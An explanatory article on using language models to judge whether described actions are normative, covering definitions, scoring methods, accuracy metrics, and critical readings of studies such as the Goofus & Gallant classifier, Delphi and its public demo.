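# Language models as judges of whether actions described in text are normative, and how reliable their judgements are

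## What is judged, and how a language model gives a judgement

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to appear where. Given a short description of something a person does, it can judge whether people in a particular society would find the action acceptable. Researchers have used such judgements to steer text generators and game-playing agents away from conduct that people would object to. Whether the judgements are reliable enough for this depends a good deal on exactly what the researchers asked the model to judge and how they obtained its answer.

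Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 short scenarios, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate how appropriate Americans would find each one, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The model estimated 2.73 for reading in church, but the Americans who rated that scenario, about 40 of them, gave it 6.43 on average. The researchers suspect that the respondents thought of hymns and scripture, while the model's figure fits somebody reading alone and disturbing the service, though they call this kind of explanation speculative. The 2.73 is a *verdict*, which is the label or score that a model or a person gives an action, as distinct from any reasons offered for it.

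### What counts as normative

The terms come from Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), who in *Learning Norms from Stories* call behaviour *normative* when it conforms to the norms that a society expects people to follow, and *non-normative* when it departs from them. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) add that the norms hold for a specific set of people. Whether an action is normative therefore depends on whose norms apply. Their example of a sentence that such a system has to judge, "He finished his chores before playing", describes a normative action in the American households that their training material depicts. Greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek may be normative in one country but not in another.

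*Normative* is easily confused with several related ideas, probably most easily with *typical*. Many children play before doing their chores, so doing this is typical, but it still breaks the rule that chores come first. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Norms in the Wild* describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's distinction between empirical expectations, which concern what people do, and normative expectations, which concern what people think one ought to do. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), a survey of 90 societies, collected separate ratings of appropriateness and commonness, each on a six-step scale. Some datasets separate them less carefully. Frazier and colleagues told the people who labelled some of their test sentences to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising, which is at least partly a question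 about frequency. *TrustGPT* (2023), a benchmark for language models, sorts judgements expressed in words into good, bad and okay, and puts "It's normal" under okay.

An action can also be harmful without being non-normative. Someone with a soy allergy who drinks soy milk may harm themselves, but they break no social rule. Delphi, a model that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built to predict people's ethical judgements (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021), nevertheless returned "It's bad" for that case. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critical reply, objected that this is medical advice. It also pointed to Delphi's "you shouldn't" for a Mormon drinking coffee, which is a religious rule, and argued that grouping all of these under morality conflates different kinds of judgement. Conversely, the 90-society survey suggests that harm is not the only reason people judge a behaviour non-normative.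 Its participants could name vulgarity, lack of consideration or lack of sense as the main problem with a behaviour, and the survey defines only lack of consideration in terms of bad consequences for others.

An action can be *legal* and still be judged rude. No law requires anyone to answer a friend's phone call, but Delphi says of ignoring one, "It's rude", and most people would probably agree. In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers write 292,000 rules of thumb, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5am, and then label each on a dozen dimensions, including legality, moral judgement, cultural pressure and expected agreement. Their plots show that the illegal actions are mostly ones people see as bad and feel strong pressure against. For other actions, moral judgement and pressure don't always match. People judge some actions morally good or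 bad but feel no pressure either way, and feel heavy pressure about others they consider morally neutral.

In the work on normative classifiers, a normative action is one that a given society expects or accepts, whether or not it is morally right. A white customer who sat down beside Black customers at a segregated lunch counter broke the norm of that place but did nothing wrong. Norms can last without being good, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, many are inefficient and even widely unpopular. Jiang and colleagues describe their aim as descriptive. They want to model what people judge, and they disclaim any attempt to say how people ought to act. In philosophy, however, "normative ethics" means the study of how people ought to act, and Forbes and colleagues use the phrase in that sense.

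### The judgement as a prior

In statistics a prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before looking at the data in hand. Bayes' rule then revises it:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Suppose H is the claim that helping a customer is normative for a clerk in a particular post office, and D is a label from an informant who works there. A model assigns P(H) = 0.8, and the informant, who is right three times in four, labels the action non-normative. The revised probability is (0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75), or about 0.57, so H is less probable than before but still more likely true than false.

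The papers use the word "prior" more loosely than this. For Frazier and colleagues, the prior is the trained model itself, which can sort behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable without any labelled actions from the new task. They offer it as a complement to imitation learning, where a system learns by copying human demonstrations. Demonstrations are expensive to collect and a poor way to teach a system what not to do. Al Nahian and colleagues define a *normative prior* as a model that biases an agent towards actions that conform to expected norms. In practice, they multiply the agent's own rewards or action scores by numbers from the classifier, without computing a revised probability.

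A Bayesian prior has less influence as evidence accumulates, whereas the classifier in that experiment doesn't change, so a mistake in it keeps pushing the agent the same way however long the agent plays. The looser use of "prior" still matches the statistical one in that the estimate exists before any evidence from the task.

### Three ways to obtain a verdict

Every method starts with *pretraining*, which adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, on a very large amount of text until the network predicts missing or upcoming words well. Nobody labels actions as good or bad at this stage, so whatever the network learns about conduct comes from how people write about it. The network also learns to turn a piece of text into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts that people use in similar ways tend to get similar embeddings.

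**A fine-tuned classifier.** *Fine-tuning* means training a pretrained model further on labelled examples of one task. Frazier and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, on sentences from a children's comic strip in which one boy behaves well and the other badly. BERT adds a special marker to each input, and the embedding of that marker summarises the sentence. A final layer converts this summary into two raw scores, called *logits*, one for normative and one for non-normative. A logit can take any value, positive or negative, and means little by itself.

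A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the sentence about chores gets logits of 2.0 for normative and 0.5 for non-normative, the probability of normative is e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5), or about 0.82. Logits of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability, since only the difference between them matters. A model of this kind is called a *normative classifier*. Applying it to a new kind of text without first training it on examples of that kind is called *zero-shot transfer*.

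The verdict can depend on whether one uses the label or the gap between the two scores. Al Nahian and colleagues report rescaled scores for the actions in their test games, averaged over several wordings written by crowd workers. "Help teammates" scores 0.363 for normative and 0.200 for non-normative, while "annoy teammates" scores 0.345 and 0.218. Labelling each action by its larger score makes both normative. The gap is a little wider for helping, which helps somewhat in ranking the two actions but not in making a yes-or-no decision.

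A fine-tuned model can also answer in words. Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgements by crowd workers and gives both a class (positive, neutral or negative) and a short phrase. It calls mowing the lawn late at night "rude", but answers "It's okay" if you live in the middle of nowhere. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) describes its training as covering free-form questions, yes/no questions and comparisons of two actions. A comparison only ranks the two actions, so one can be placed above the other even when both are bad.

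**A position along a direction.** This method requires no further training of the language model. An embedding is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers collect phrases for actions that people approve of and phrases for actions that they disapprove of, then look for a line through the space along which the two groups separate, called a *moral direction*. To judge a new phrase, they measure how far along this line its embedding falls by multiplying the embedding and the direction entry by entry and adding up the products.

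For example, with only two dimensions and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), a phrase at (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and a phrase at (−1, −2) scores −2.2. The zero point and the size of a unit have no meaning until someone has checked the scores against human ratings. A person also has to say which end of the line is good.

Most recent work prompts the model for a judgement directly. Strimling and colleagues told the model to imagine a number of people from the United States rating a scenario, estimate their average rating, and write only the number. They specified that "writing on a bus" means writing while riding the bus, not on its surface. Because a language model's replies vary between runs, they asked each question five times and averaged the answers. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) uses nearly the same prompt,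 with a blank for the name of the society and a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. A variant asks for the average rating twenty years earlier. The template inserts scenarios without adjusting the grammar, so the models receive phrases like "the appropriateness of argue at a party".

The numbers a model prints look more precise than they are. In the study by Strimling and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 kept giving the same few values, such as 2.35, 6.75 and 7.85. Researchers who can inspect the network's scores can instead ask a question that invites "acceptable" or "unacceptable" as the next word and read the probability of each, which at least shows how close the judgement was. If the probabilities are 0.42 and 0.14, with the rest spread over other words, dividing each by their sum gives 0.75 for "acceptable" and 0.25 for "unacceptable".

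The wording of a prompt also determines whether a model rates an action itself ("Is it appropriate to read in church?") or predicts how people would rate it ("What average would Americans give it?"). Strimling and colleagues asked models for predictions but compared the results with people's own ratings. They defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting a shared standard. It is also disputed whether predicting opinion amounts to moral judgement.

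### Accurate about what?

A model is *consistent* if it gives the same verdict each time it is asked the same question, even in different words. It is *accurate* if its verdict matches something outside the model. If GPT-4.5 had returned 2.73 for reading in church on every query, it would have been perfectly consistent but still 3.70 points too low. Averaging repeated answers reduces random variation but not *systematic error*, which recurs in the same direction across runs or models. Asking another model may not help either. Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated reading in church too low, while GPT-5 rated it too high. Checking consistency is still useful because it can reveal mistakes without a survey. If a model calls an action fine in one wording and wrong in another that means the same, at least one of those verdicts must be mistaken.

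Studies compare a model's judgements with different outside standards, and a good score against one may be weak evidence of how the model would do against another. Often the standard is a set of labels from a single source. For example, Frazier and colleagues count a comic-strip sentence as normative if it describes the well-behaved boy, so a perfect score on those sentences means the model agrees with the writers of one American magazine.

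The 6.43 for reading in church reflects a broader target, average opinion. But an average hides the *spread* of opinion. If everybody rates one action 4 or 5, and half the public rates another 0 while the other half rates it 9, both actions average about 4.5. A model that returns 4.5 for each leaves out the more interesting fact about the second, which is that the public is divided over it. Some test sets exclude items with much disagreement. Frazier and colleagues, for example, took items from a book of story plots and kept only those on which at most one of five raters dissented. The remaining labels are *consensus labels*, and they make a test easier because the doubtful cases are gone.

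Whether an action is actually right is a separate question, and none of these labels or ratings can serve as its answer key, because each records what some group of people thought.

### Measures of agreement and error

Suppose a test set holds 100 descriptions of behaviour, 80 normative and 20 non-normative, and a classifier has to flag the non-normative ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
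|---|---|---|
| Non-normative (20) | 12 | 8 |
| Normative (80) | 4 | 76 |

*Accuracy* is the share of correct verdicts, here 12 + 76 out of 100, or 88%. How good that is depends on the *base rate*, the share of the test set that belongs to each class. In this set, 80% of the items should not be flagged, so a program that never flags anything is 80% accurate. The classifier does eight percentage points better.

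*Precision* is the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, here 12 of 16, or 0.75. *Recall* is the share of items that should have been flagged and were, here 12 of 20, or 0.60. Some papers combine the two into an F1 score, here 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. All three depend on which class is the target. If the target is *normative* behaviour instead, the same results give a precision of 76 of 84, about 0.90, and a recall of 76 of 80, or 0.95. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states the class.

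The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) avoids this by using all four cells of the table. Multiply the two correct counts, subtract the product of the two wrong counts, and divide by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

MCC = (12 × 76 − 4 × 8) / √(16 × 84 × 20 × 80) ≈ 0.60

A perfect classifier scores 1, random guessing scores about 0, and a classifier that is always wrong scores −1. The formula divides by zero for the program that never flags anything, so researchers record its score as 0 by convention.

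*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two sets of verdicts agree beyond chance, and researchers often use it to compare two human raters. In the example, the verdicts and the labels agree on 88% of items. If the classifier had assigned its 16 flags at random, the expected agreement would be 0.16 × 0.20 + 0.84 × 0.80, or 70.4%. Kappa is the actual gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or about 0.59. The lazy program scores 0 on this measure too.

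For ratings on a scale, *correlation* measures whether a model's scores rise and fall in step with people's, and *mean absolute error* (MAE) measures how far apart the two are on average. Say people rate three actions 2, 5 and 8, and a model gives 3, 6 and 9. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model rates every action one point higher than people do, which gives an MAE of one point. Papers often report R², which in this setting is the correlation squared.

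R² and error can rank models differently. Strimling and colleagues found a higher R² for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 (0.91 against 0.89), but also a larger error (0.81 points against 0.68). Which model is better depends on the use. Picking the most acceptable of several actions requires the model to order them correctly, while blocking every action below a fixed score requires the scores to be accurate.

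Strimling and colleagues call a low error good *calibration*. More broadly, calibration is how well a model's stated numbers or confidence match the size or spread of people's actual ratings. For a classifier that reports probabilities, the usual check is to take the verdicts it gave with a certain confidence, such as 90%, and count how many match the human labels. If only 60% match, the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points. For opinions, the check compares the predicted spread with the actual one. If a model predicts that 90% of people approve of an action and only 60% do, it is right about the majority view but overestimates its share by 30 percentage points.

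## Classifiers trained on labelled descriptions of behaviour

Frazier and colleagues trained their classifier on *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that has run in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since the 1940s. Gallant is a well-behaved boy and Goofus a badly behaved one, so the character in each sentence determined its label, and nobody had to judge the sentences one by one.

### The comic-strip study

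The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, leaving out earlier ones because social conventions have changed a great deal since the strip began. They also replaced the boys' names with pronouns like "he" or "they", because a model could otherwise have got every answer right by learning that Goofus always misbehaves. They used half of the sentences for training and the other half for testing.

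They fine-tuned BERT and a similar pretrained model, XLNet, and compared them with two older kinds of network, a bidirectional LSTM and a deep pyramid CNN. The LSTM processes a sentence word by word in both directions. The CNN was designed for sentiment analysis, which means deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. They also asked 20 people to sort sentences from the strip.

| | Accuracy | MCC |
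|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 90.8% | 0.818 |
| XLNet, fine-tuned | 84.6% | 0.702 |
| Human raters | 81.8% | |
| Deep pyramid CNN | 75.4% | 0.538 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 68.7% | 0.417 |
| BERT, not fine-tuned | 61.4% | 0.267 |
| XLNet, not fine-tuned | 60.6% | 0.214 |

(The paper also prints an MCC of 0.277 for the human raters. This can't be right if their accuracy, precision and recall are, since those three figures together imply about 0.65.)

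The printed scores imply that about half of the test sentences were normative, so a program that always gave the same answer would score about 51%. BERT without fine-tuning scored ten points higher, and fine-tuning added another 29. The low score before fine-tuning is weak evidence about what BERT had learned from pretraining, because the final layer, which turns an embedding into a judgement, has no useful weights until it is trained on the task.

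BERT's higher score is weak evidence that it judges behaviour better than people do. It had been trained on nearly 700 labelled sentences from the same strip, while the raters had to rely on their own sense of what is acceptable. The correct labels also record which boy a sentence is about, and a model could pick this up partly from the way the magazine's writers describe each boy. The raters seldom marked Goofus's actions as normative (their precision was 0.925), but they marked almost a quarter of Gallant's as non-normative. One possible reason is that they followed the procedure used to label the other test sets, in which people had to consider whether the behaviour was surprising, and behaviour as good as Gallant's might surprise people.

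### Transfer to plot points and science fiction

A classifier that works only on *Goofus & Gallant* would have little use as a prior, so the researchers also tested their models on two other text collections.

*Plotto* is a 1928 book of 1,462 ready-made plot events for writers. Frazier and colleagues removed events that were overtly racist or misogynistic, which left 900, and hired American workers through an online marketplace to label these. The other collection came from plot summaries on fan websites for series and films such as *Star Trek*, *Babylon 5* and *Star Wars*. The researchers picked out sentences in which a character does something and split those that described both good and bad behaviour, which gave 800 events.

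They tested each model twice. In the zero-shot test, the models had learned only from the comic strip. For the fine-tuned test, the models were trained further on labelled examples from the new collection. The table also includes the score of a program that always gives the more common answer. The paper doesn't report this score, but it can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

| | Always guessing | Best zero-shot model | Best fine-tuned model |
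|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | about 74% | 74.1% (BERT) | 83.8% (BERT and XLNet) |
| Science fiction | about 63% | 73.1% (XLNet) | 87.4% (BERT) |

On *Plotto*, then, the best zero-shot classifier was no more accurate than a program that ignores the text. The calculation behind this is short. Let *p* be the share of plot points in the positive class, the one for which the paper reports precision and recall. Zero-shot BERT had a recall of 0.535, so it found 0.535*p* of these and missed 0.465*p*. Its precision was 0.494, so for every correct positive verdict it gave (1 / 0.494) − 1, or about 1.02, wrong ones. This adds 0.548*p* false positives. The missed items and the false positives together make up all the errors, and an accuracy of 74.1% means errors of 25.9%:

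0.465*p* + 0.548*p* = 0.259, so *p* ≈ 0.256

About 26% of the plot points are in the positive class and 74% are in the negative class. For every 1,000 plot points, the verdicts would be as follows.

| | BERT: positive | BERT: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive class (256) | 137 | 119 |
| Negative class (744) | 140 | 604 |

BERT gets 741 right, and a program that always answers "negative" gets 744. The same calculation with the scores of XLNet or the fine-tuned models also gives a share of about 26%, so a misprint is unlikely to be the cause.

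BERT had still learned something that transferred. It gave a positive verdict to 54% of the items in the positive class and to only 19% of the others, and its MCC was 0.338. The bidirectional LSTM reached a similar accuracy of 73.7% after fine-tuning on *Plotto*, but its MCC of 0.064 was barely better than chance.

For the comic strip, the researchers treated normative sentences as the positive class. If they did the same here, only about a quarter of the plot points are normative, which is plausible in a book that builds its plots on conflict. In that case, slightly more than half of the plot points that BERT classified as normative were not, which the accuracy of 74.1% does not show.

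The zero-shot results on science fiction are stronger than their accuracy relative to *Plotto* suggests. Frazier and colleagues describe transfer to science fiction as worse, and accuracy was one point lower, but XLNet's 73.1% was ten points above guessing, and its MCC was 0.427. Cleaner labels may have helped, since the science-fiction set kept only events on which all the raters agreed.

The better model also differed between the two datasets. XLNet did better on science fiction but scored only 54.3% on *Plotto*, where it put far too many plot points in the positive class. BERT did better on *Plotto* but scored 65.0% on science fiction, barely above guessing. Someone who needs a zero-shot classifier has no labels from the new task, so they can't test which model to use. If they had some labels, they could test both models, but the results suggest that fine-tuning would be a much better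 use of those labels.

Later papers have described these results more favourably. In 2021, Al Nahian and colleagues, who include the same researchers, wrote that the classifier had reached 83% and 85% in zero-shot transfer. But the version of the study published in 2020 has the same tables as the 2019 preprint, with zero-shot scores of 74.1% and 73.1%. The 83% resembles the fine-tuned score on *Plotto*, so somebody most likely confused the two kinds of test. The 85% matches none of the accuracies for science fiction. *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (2020), which used the classifier to retrain a text generator, also describes its zero-shot performance as high, which is hard to defend, at least for *Plotto*.

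### Which items the tests kept

Every score on the two new collections also depends on which items the researchers kept. They kept a *Plotto* event if no more than one person in five dissented, which left 555 of the 900. They kept a science-fiction event only if nobody dissented, which left 445 of the 800. The tests therefore leave out 38% of the *Plotto* events and 44% of the science-fiction events, the ones people agreed on least.

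A classifier in use can't skip the doubtful cases, and the fine-tuned models' scores of 83.8% and 87.4% don't measure how they handle them. Many of these cases may have no correct label.

The *Plotto* raters were told to consider whether behaviour was surprising, which causes a different problem. It is unsurprising for a thief to steal, so a rater who took the instruction literally might have labelled the theft normative, while another labelled it non-normative because theft is wrong. It is impossible to tell from the labels how often this happened, but some of the disagreement that led to discarded events may have come from the instruction rather than from different views about norms.

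For science fiction, raters had to judge each event by the standards of its fictional world, so that they would not mark every use of a ray gun as strange. But the classifier receives one sentence and no description of that world. Firing on another ship could be defence or an unprovoked attack, depending on what happened earlier in the episode. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not use context from outside the sentence. Some of the zero-shot errors may therefore be cases that nobody could get right from the sentence alone.

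### The comic strip again, in 2025

Six years later, the team used the same 1,387 texts in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025). They trained on 832 and tested on 555. Fine-tuned BERT reached an accuracy of 94.05%, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, reached 93.69%.

They also ran a ready-made sentiment model on the same test sentences to check whether the classifier could just be picking up on pleasant and unpleasant wording. The sentiment model scored 62.46%, and they conclude that judging sentiment and judging normativity are different tasks. This is what one would expect, since "I'm sorry" sounds negative but is often the right thing to say, and people can boast cheerfully about things they shouldn't have done. The classifier could still be relying on other patterns in how the strip's writers phrase things, because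 the test sentences come from the same writers.

A second experiment in the same paper gives reason for caution about the 94%. The researchers had pictures for 819 of the panels and trained separate models on this smaller set to see whether images help. A model that combined pictures and text reached 76.8%, while the best version of BERT reached only 72.9% on text alone. (Guessing would score about 59% on this test, going by the printed precision and recall.) The 21-point drop from 94% is strange, because the training set was only about a fifth smaller, with 655 panels against 832. Noise in a test of about 160 items would not explain a drop that large. The cause is unclear, and it would be unwise to quote the 94% without the 72.9%.

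Al Nahian and colleagues mention one sentence that their model struggles with, in which a boy tells his father that he thinks he has broken his camera and apologises. The sentence has only one label, although a sensible person would probably want to give it two, because breaking the camera is bad but admitting it is good.

The 2025 corpus also records which social principle each action upholds or breaks. The researchers first had three crowd workers label each of 400 panels from a list of 27 values. Agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.54). The workers often picked different principles for the same action, partly because one action can involve several. For example, doing homework before watching television could show responsibility or obedience.

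The researchers then told GPT-4o whether the action in each panel followed or violated a principle, so the model only had to name the principle, not judge whether the action was normative. People who checked a sample accepted at least one of its two suggestions 93% of the time and both 61% of the time. BERT, trained on these labels, matched the main principle in about 53% of cases and one of the two in about 75%. Predicting whether the magazine disapproves of an action is evidently much easier than predicting which principle is at stake.

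### Larger collections

A strip about two boys leaves out most of adult life, including mortgages, divorces and hospital wards, and it appears only once a month. From 2020, researchers collected judgements on a far larger scale to cover more situations.

Social Chemistry 101, by Forbes and colleagues, is the largest of these sources, with 292,000 rules of thumb. A rule such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" contains both an action and a judgement of it, so it is easy to convert into a training example with the action as the input and "kind" as the answer. SCRUPLES, from the same year, collects 32,000 real-life anecdotes with judgements from an online forum. Moral Stories, published in 2021, has 12,000 short stories by crowd workers, each with a situation, an action and its consequence.

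Al Nahian and colleagues (2025) object that data from forums and crowd workers reflects the biases of those communities, whereas professionals wrote *Goofus & Gallant* to teach manners. They have a point about quality control, but *Goofus & Gallant* also reflects its magazine's point of view, and fewer than a thousand training sentences can't teach a model much about situations they don't cover. Al Nahian and colleagues concede that the corpus is small and that a two-way label is coarse.

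Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a benchmark of five tasks, in 2020. Four tasks are each based on a strand of moral philosophy: justice (what people are due), deontology (duties), virtue ethics (character) and utilitarianism (wellbeing). The fifth, commonsense morality, uses short and long descriptions of behaviour. Only this task resembles sorting actions into normative and non-normative, so a model's average score across all five is a poor guide to how well it does that.

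Each task has a regular test set and a hard one. The hard items come from adversarial filtering, in which researchers run existing models over candidate items and remove those the models answer easily. This keeps a benchmark from becoming trivial too quickly, but it also makes the score hard to interpret in absolute terms. A model that gets 60% on the hard set doesn't necessarily get 40% of everyday cases wrong, because the filtering favoured items that confused the models of 2020.

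### How Delphi learned

Delphi combines several of these collections. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it in three stages, described in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), the journal version of work first released in 2021. They started with T5, a pretrained language model from Google with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They then used UNICORN, a version of T5 trained further on common-sense questions. This helps because judging whether a child may touch an electric socket with a coin, for example, requires knowing what electricity does. Finally, they trained UNICORN on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their own collection of 1.7 million judgements.

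Most of the Norm Bank comes from Social Chemistry 101, which supplied about 1.5 million examples. Moral Stories supplied 144,000, and Social Bias Frames, a collection about offensive remarks, supplied 28,000. ETHICS supplied 21,000, all short scenarios from its commonsense task.

The 1.7 million judgements include many variants of the same opinion, because Jiang and colleagues used templates and automatic rules to make several examples out of one. For instance, they reversed the rule about protecting people's feelings to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and paired it with the answer "no, it is kind". This method produced 478,000 statements for Delphi to agree or disagree with. They made another 1.2 million examples by combining actions with situations and intentions, or by turning statements into questions. They also varied the punctuation and word forms so that Delphi would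 cope with untidy input. The 1.5 million examples from Social Chemistry average about five per rule of thumb.

Delphi reached an accuracy of 86.9% with only 0.1% of its training data, or about 1,700 examples, and 93.2% with all of it. The variety of the examples seems to have mattered as well as their number. A version trained on a mixture that included actions in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library", did better than one trained on simple actions such as "speaking" (89.7% against 87.1%), even though the mixture was one-seventh the size.

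### What 92.8% measures

The accuracy usually quoted for Delphi is 92.8%. Jiang and colleagues introduce this as the share of unseen Norm Bank examples on which Delphi's prediction matches the crowd workers' label, but the method they describe is slightly different. Delphi answered 1,000 test examples in its own words, and three new crowd workers judged by majority whether each answer was plausible. Calling an answer plausible is a weaker endorsement than giving the same answer independently, since someone might accept both "it's okay" and "it's rude" for ignoring a call from a friend after a quarrel. An automatic comparison with the original labels gave a similar figure, 93.2%, which is reassuring. However, its two-way scoring merged "good" with "up to the individual", so it did not penalise a model for confusing admirable actions with merely permissible ones.

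In a separate test, the researchers wrote 259 situations that add context to a simple action. Delphi judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is okay, and that killing a bear to please a child is wrong. Whenever the added context changed people's judgement, Delphi's changed in the same direction. Agreement fell to 74.5% when the researchers also counted the size of the change. A word filter couldn't adjust to context this way, and neither could a model that had only memorised verdicts on individual actions.

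Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi on ETHICS, after training it on 100 examples from each task. Its accuracy was between 2.5% and 100.9% higher, in relative terms, than that of the baseline models. The top figure means that accuracy doubled, which is possible only if the baseline got less than half the answers right, so it reflects the baseline's weakness as much as Delphi's ability. The commonsense task is a less independent test than the others, because Delphi had already trained on that task's short scenarios.

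### Comparison with general-purpose models

Jiang and colleagues argued from the start that general language models lack moral sense and must be taught it explicitly. Their main evidence was that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored only 60.2% on the Norm Bank. The journal version adds the newer GPT-3.5 (79.4%) and GPT-4 (79.5%), both well below Delphi.

But GPT-3's score rose by more than 22 points, to 82.8%, with 30 worked examples in the prompt. Thirty examples can't teach a model much about morality, so the gain evidently came mostly from showing it which answers the test expects, how to treat borderline cases and what a reply should look like. The scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from prompts without examples, so they probably understate what those models could do. Delphi's rapid improvement with only 0.1% of the training data suggests something similar about T5 and UNICORN. GPT-3 with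 examples still scored ten points below Delphi. Some of this gap is presumably due to Delphi's better judgement and some to its extensive training on the Norm Bank's conventions, but the scores do not separate the two.

All of these figures describe early models. BERT dates from 2018, and GPT-4, the newest general-purpose system in the published Norm Bank comparison, dates from March 2023. The figures help explain what fine-tuning adds, but they are not estimates of how current models would score on the same datasets. The close match that Strimling and colleagues found between GPT-5 and American survey ratings is not such an estimate either, because predicting an average on a ten-point scale is a different task, scored against different reference answers.

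### The public demo

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi on a website where anybody could type in an action and receive a verdict. By the time of the revised preprint in 2022, it had received more than four million queries. Many visitors looked for mistakes and quickly found them. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes how easily people could get racist, sexist or pro-genocidal answers from it.

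Some of Delphi's failures were merely odd. According to Carnegie Council, Delphi called spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children "reasonable", $15,000 or $15 million "okay", and $15 billion "wasteful". Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that it called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". These answers suggest that Delphi was responding more to the associations of particular words than to any view about wealth or machines. They are not strictly contradictory, since a cyborg remains partly human and $15 billion is a lot more than $15 million.

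Delphi had more serious trouble with actions that came with an excuse. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers as saying that Delphi struggles with actions that may be unlawful, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry. Being in a hurry should never make this acceptable. An emergency might, and hunger might excuse stealing to feed one's children, but people disagree about these cases, so anyone labelling them would have to take sides. In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of the unusual queries on which Delphi makes mistakes that people rarely make.

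These errors may have the same cause as Delphi's success with the bear. Training on actions with added context taught Delphi that a good purpose can excuse an otherwise bad act. To apply this correctly, it also has to compare the amount of good with the amount of harm. The Norm Bank gave it little practice with extreme cases, and the researchers say that such trade-offs are under-represented there. Few crowd workers would think to write down that genocide is wrong even if it creates jobs, because nobody they know would disagree.

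The failures show that a high score on held-out examples guarantees little once users can type whatever they like. Unusual requests may matter most for a system that is supposed to block unacceptable behaviour. The 92.8% figure could still be correct, because people hunting for mistakes choose different questions from those in the Norm Bank, and a handful of memorable answers out of four million can't be used to estimate an error rate.

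### What the researchers changed

The website gained a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes accepting terms and conditions before asking a question. The researchers also used the queries to improve the model. They selected 78,131, mostly about gender, race or other social identities, and showed each one with Delphi's answer to at least three crowd workers, who corrected the answers they thought wrong. This produced about 200,000 new examples. The researchers trained a new model, Delphi+, on these examples and the Norm Bank, and it replaced the original on the website. Delphi+ made fewer errors than Delphi about the rights of different social groups.

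Using real users' questions is a sensible way to fill gaps in a dataset, because users ask things its creators never thought of. But the workers saw Delphi's answer before giving their own, and people tend to accept an answer that looks reasonable. Some of Delphi's less obvious mistakes may therefore have survived as labels in its successor's training data.

For the 2025 article, the researchers also built a hybrid system that combines Delphi with explicit rules. The system first breaks a description into parts and rephrases it in several ways. It then collects Delphi's verdicts on all of these, along with verdicts based on ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", from the work of the philosopher Bernard Gert. It records which verdicts conflict, and an optimisation program looks for the overall judgement that leaves the fewest serious conflicts.

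For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi rates the part about achieving a greater good as positive and "mass genocide" as negative. The rule against killing also gives a negative verdict. The program sets aside the verdicts that conflict with the rest, and the final judgement is negative. Unlike Delphi alone, the hybrid system lets a person trace which verdicts led to the result and change a rule that causes mistakes.

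The hybrid improved accuracy by 3.7% on morally extreme queries from the public demo but reduced it by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. The value of this trade-off depends on how often such queries occur and how harmful a wrong answer would be. The gain is modest for a system with ten hand-written principles aimed at this kind of failure. Jiang and colleagues present the hybrid as a proof of concept and write that Delphi is not ready to serve as an authority on people's everyday ethical decisions.

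## What the models' internal representations contain

Delphi and the comic-strip classifier learned from labelled examples, so their scores can't show how much a language model learns about conduct from ordinary text. A group in Darmstadt instead looked for social norms in a model's existing embeddings, without further training on moral judgements.

### Comparing a question with two answers

Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, compared the embedding of a question with those of two opposite answers. If a model has absorbed the norm against murder, the question "Should I murder people?" ought to lie closer to "No, I should not" than to "Yes, I should". They measured closeness with the *cosine* of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when both point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The score of an action is a difference between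 two cosines:

score = cos(yes answer, question) − cos(no answer, question)

A positive score means the question lies closer to the approving answer. The wording of the question matters because an action can be allowed without being polite. The researchers therefore used ten forms of question, such as "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?", and averaged the results.

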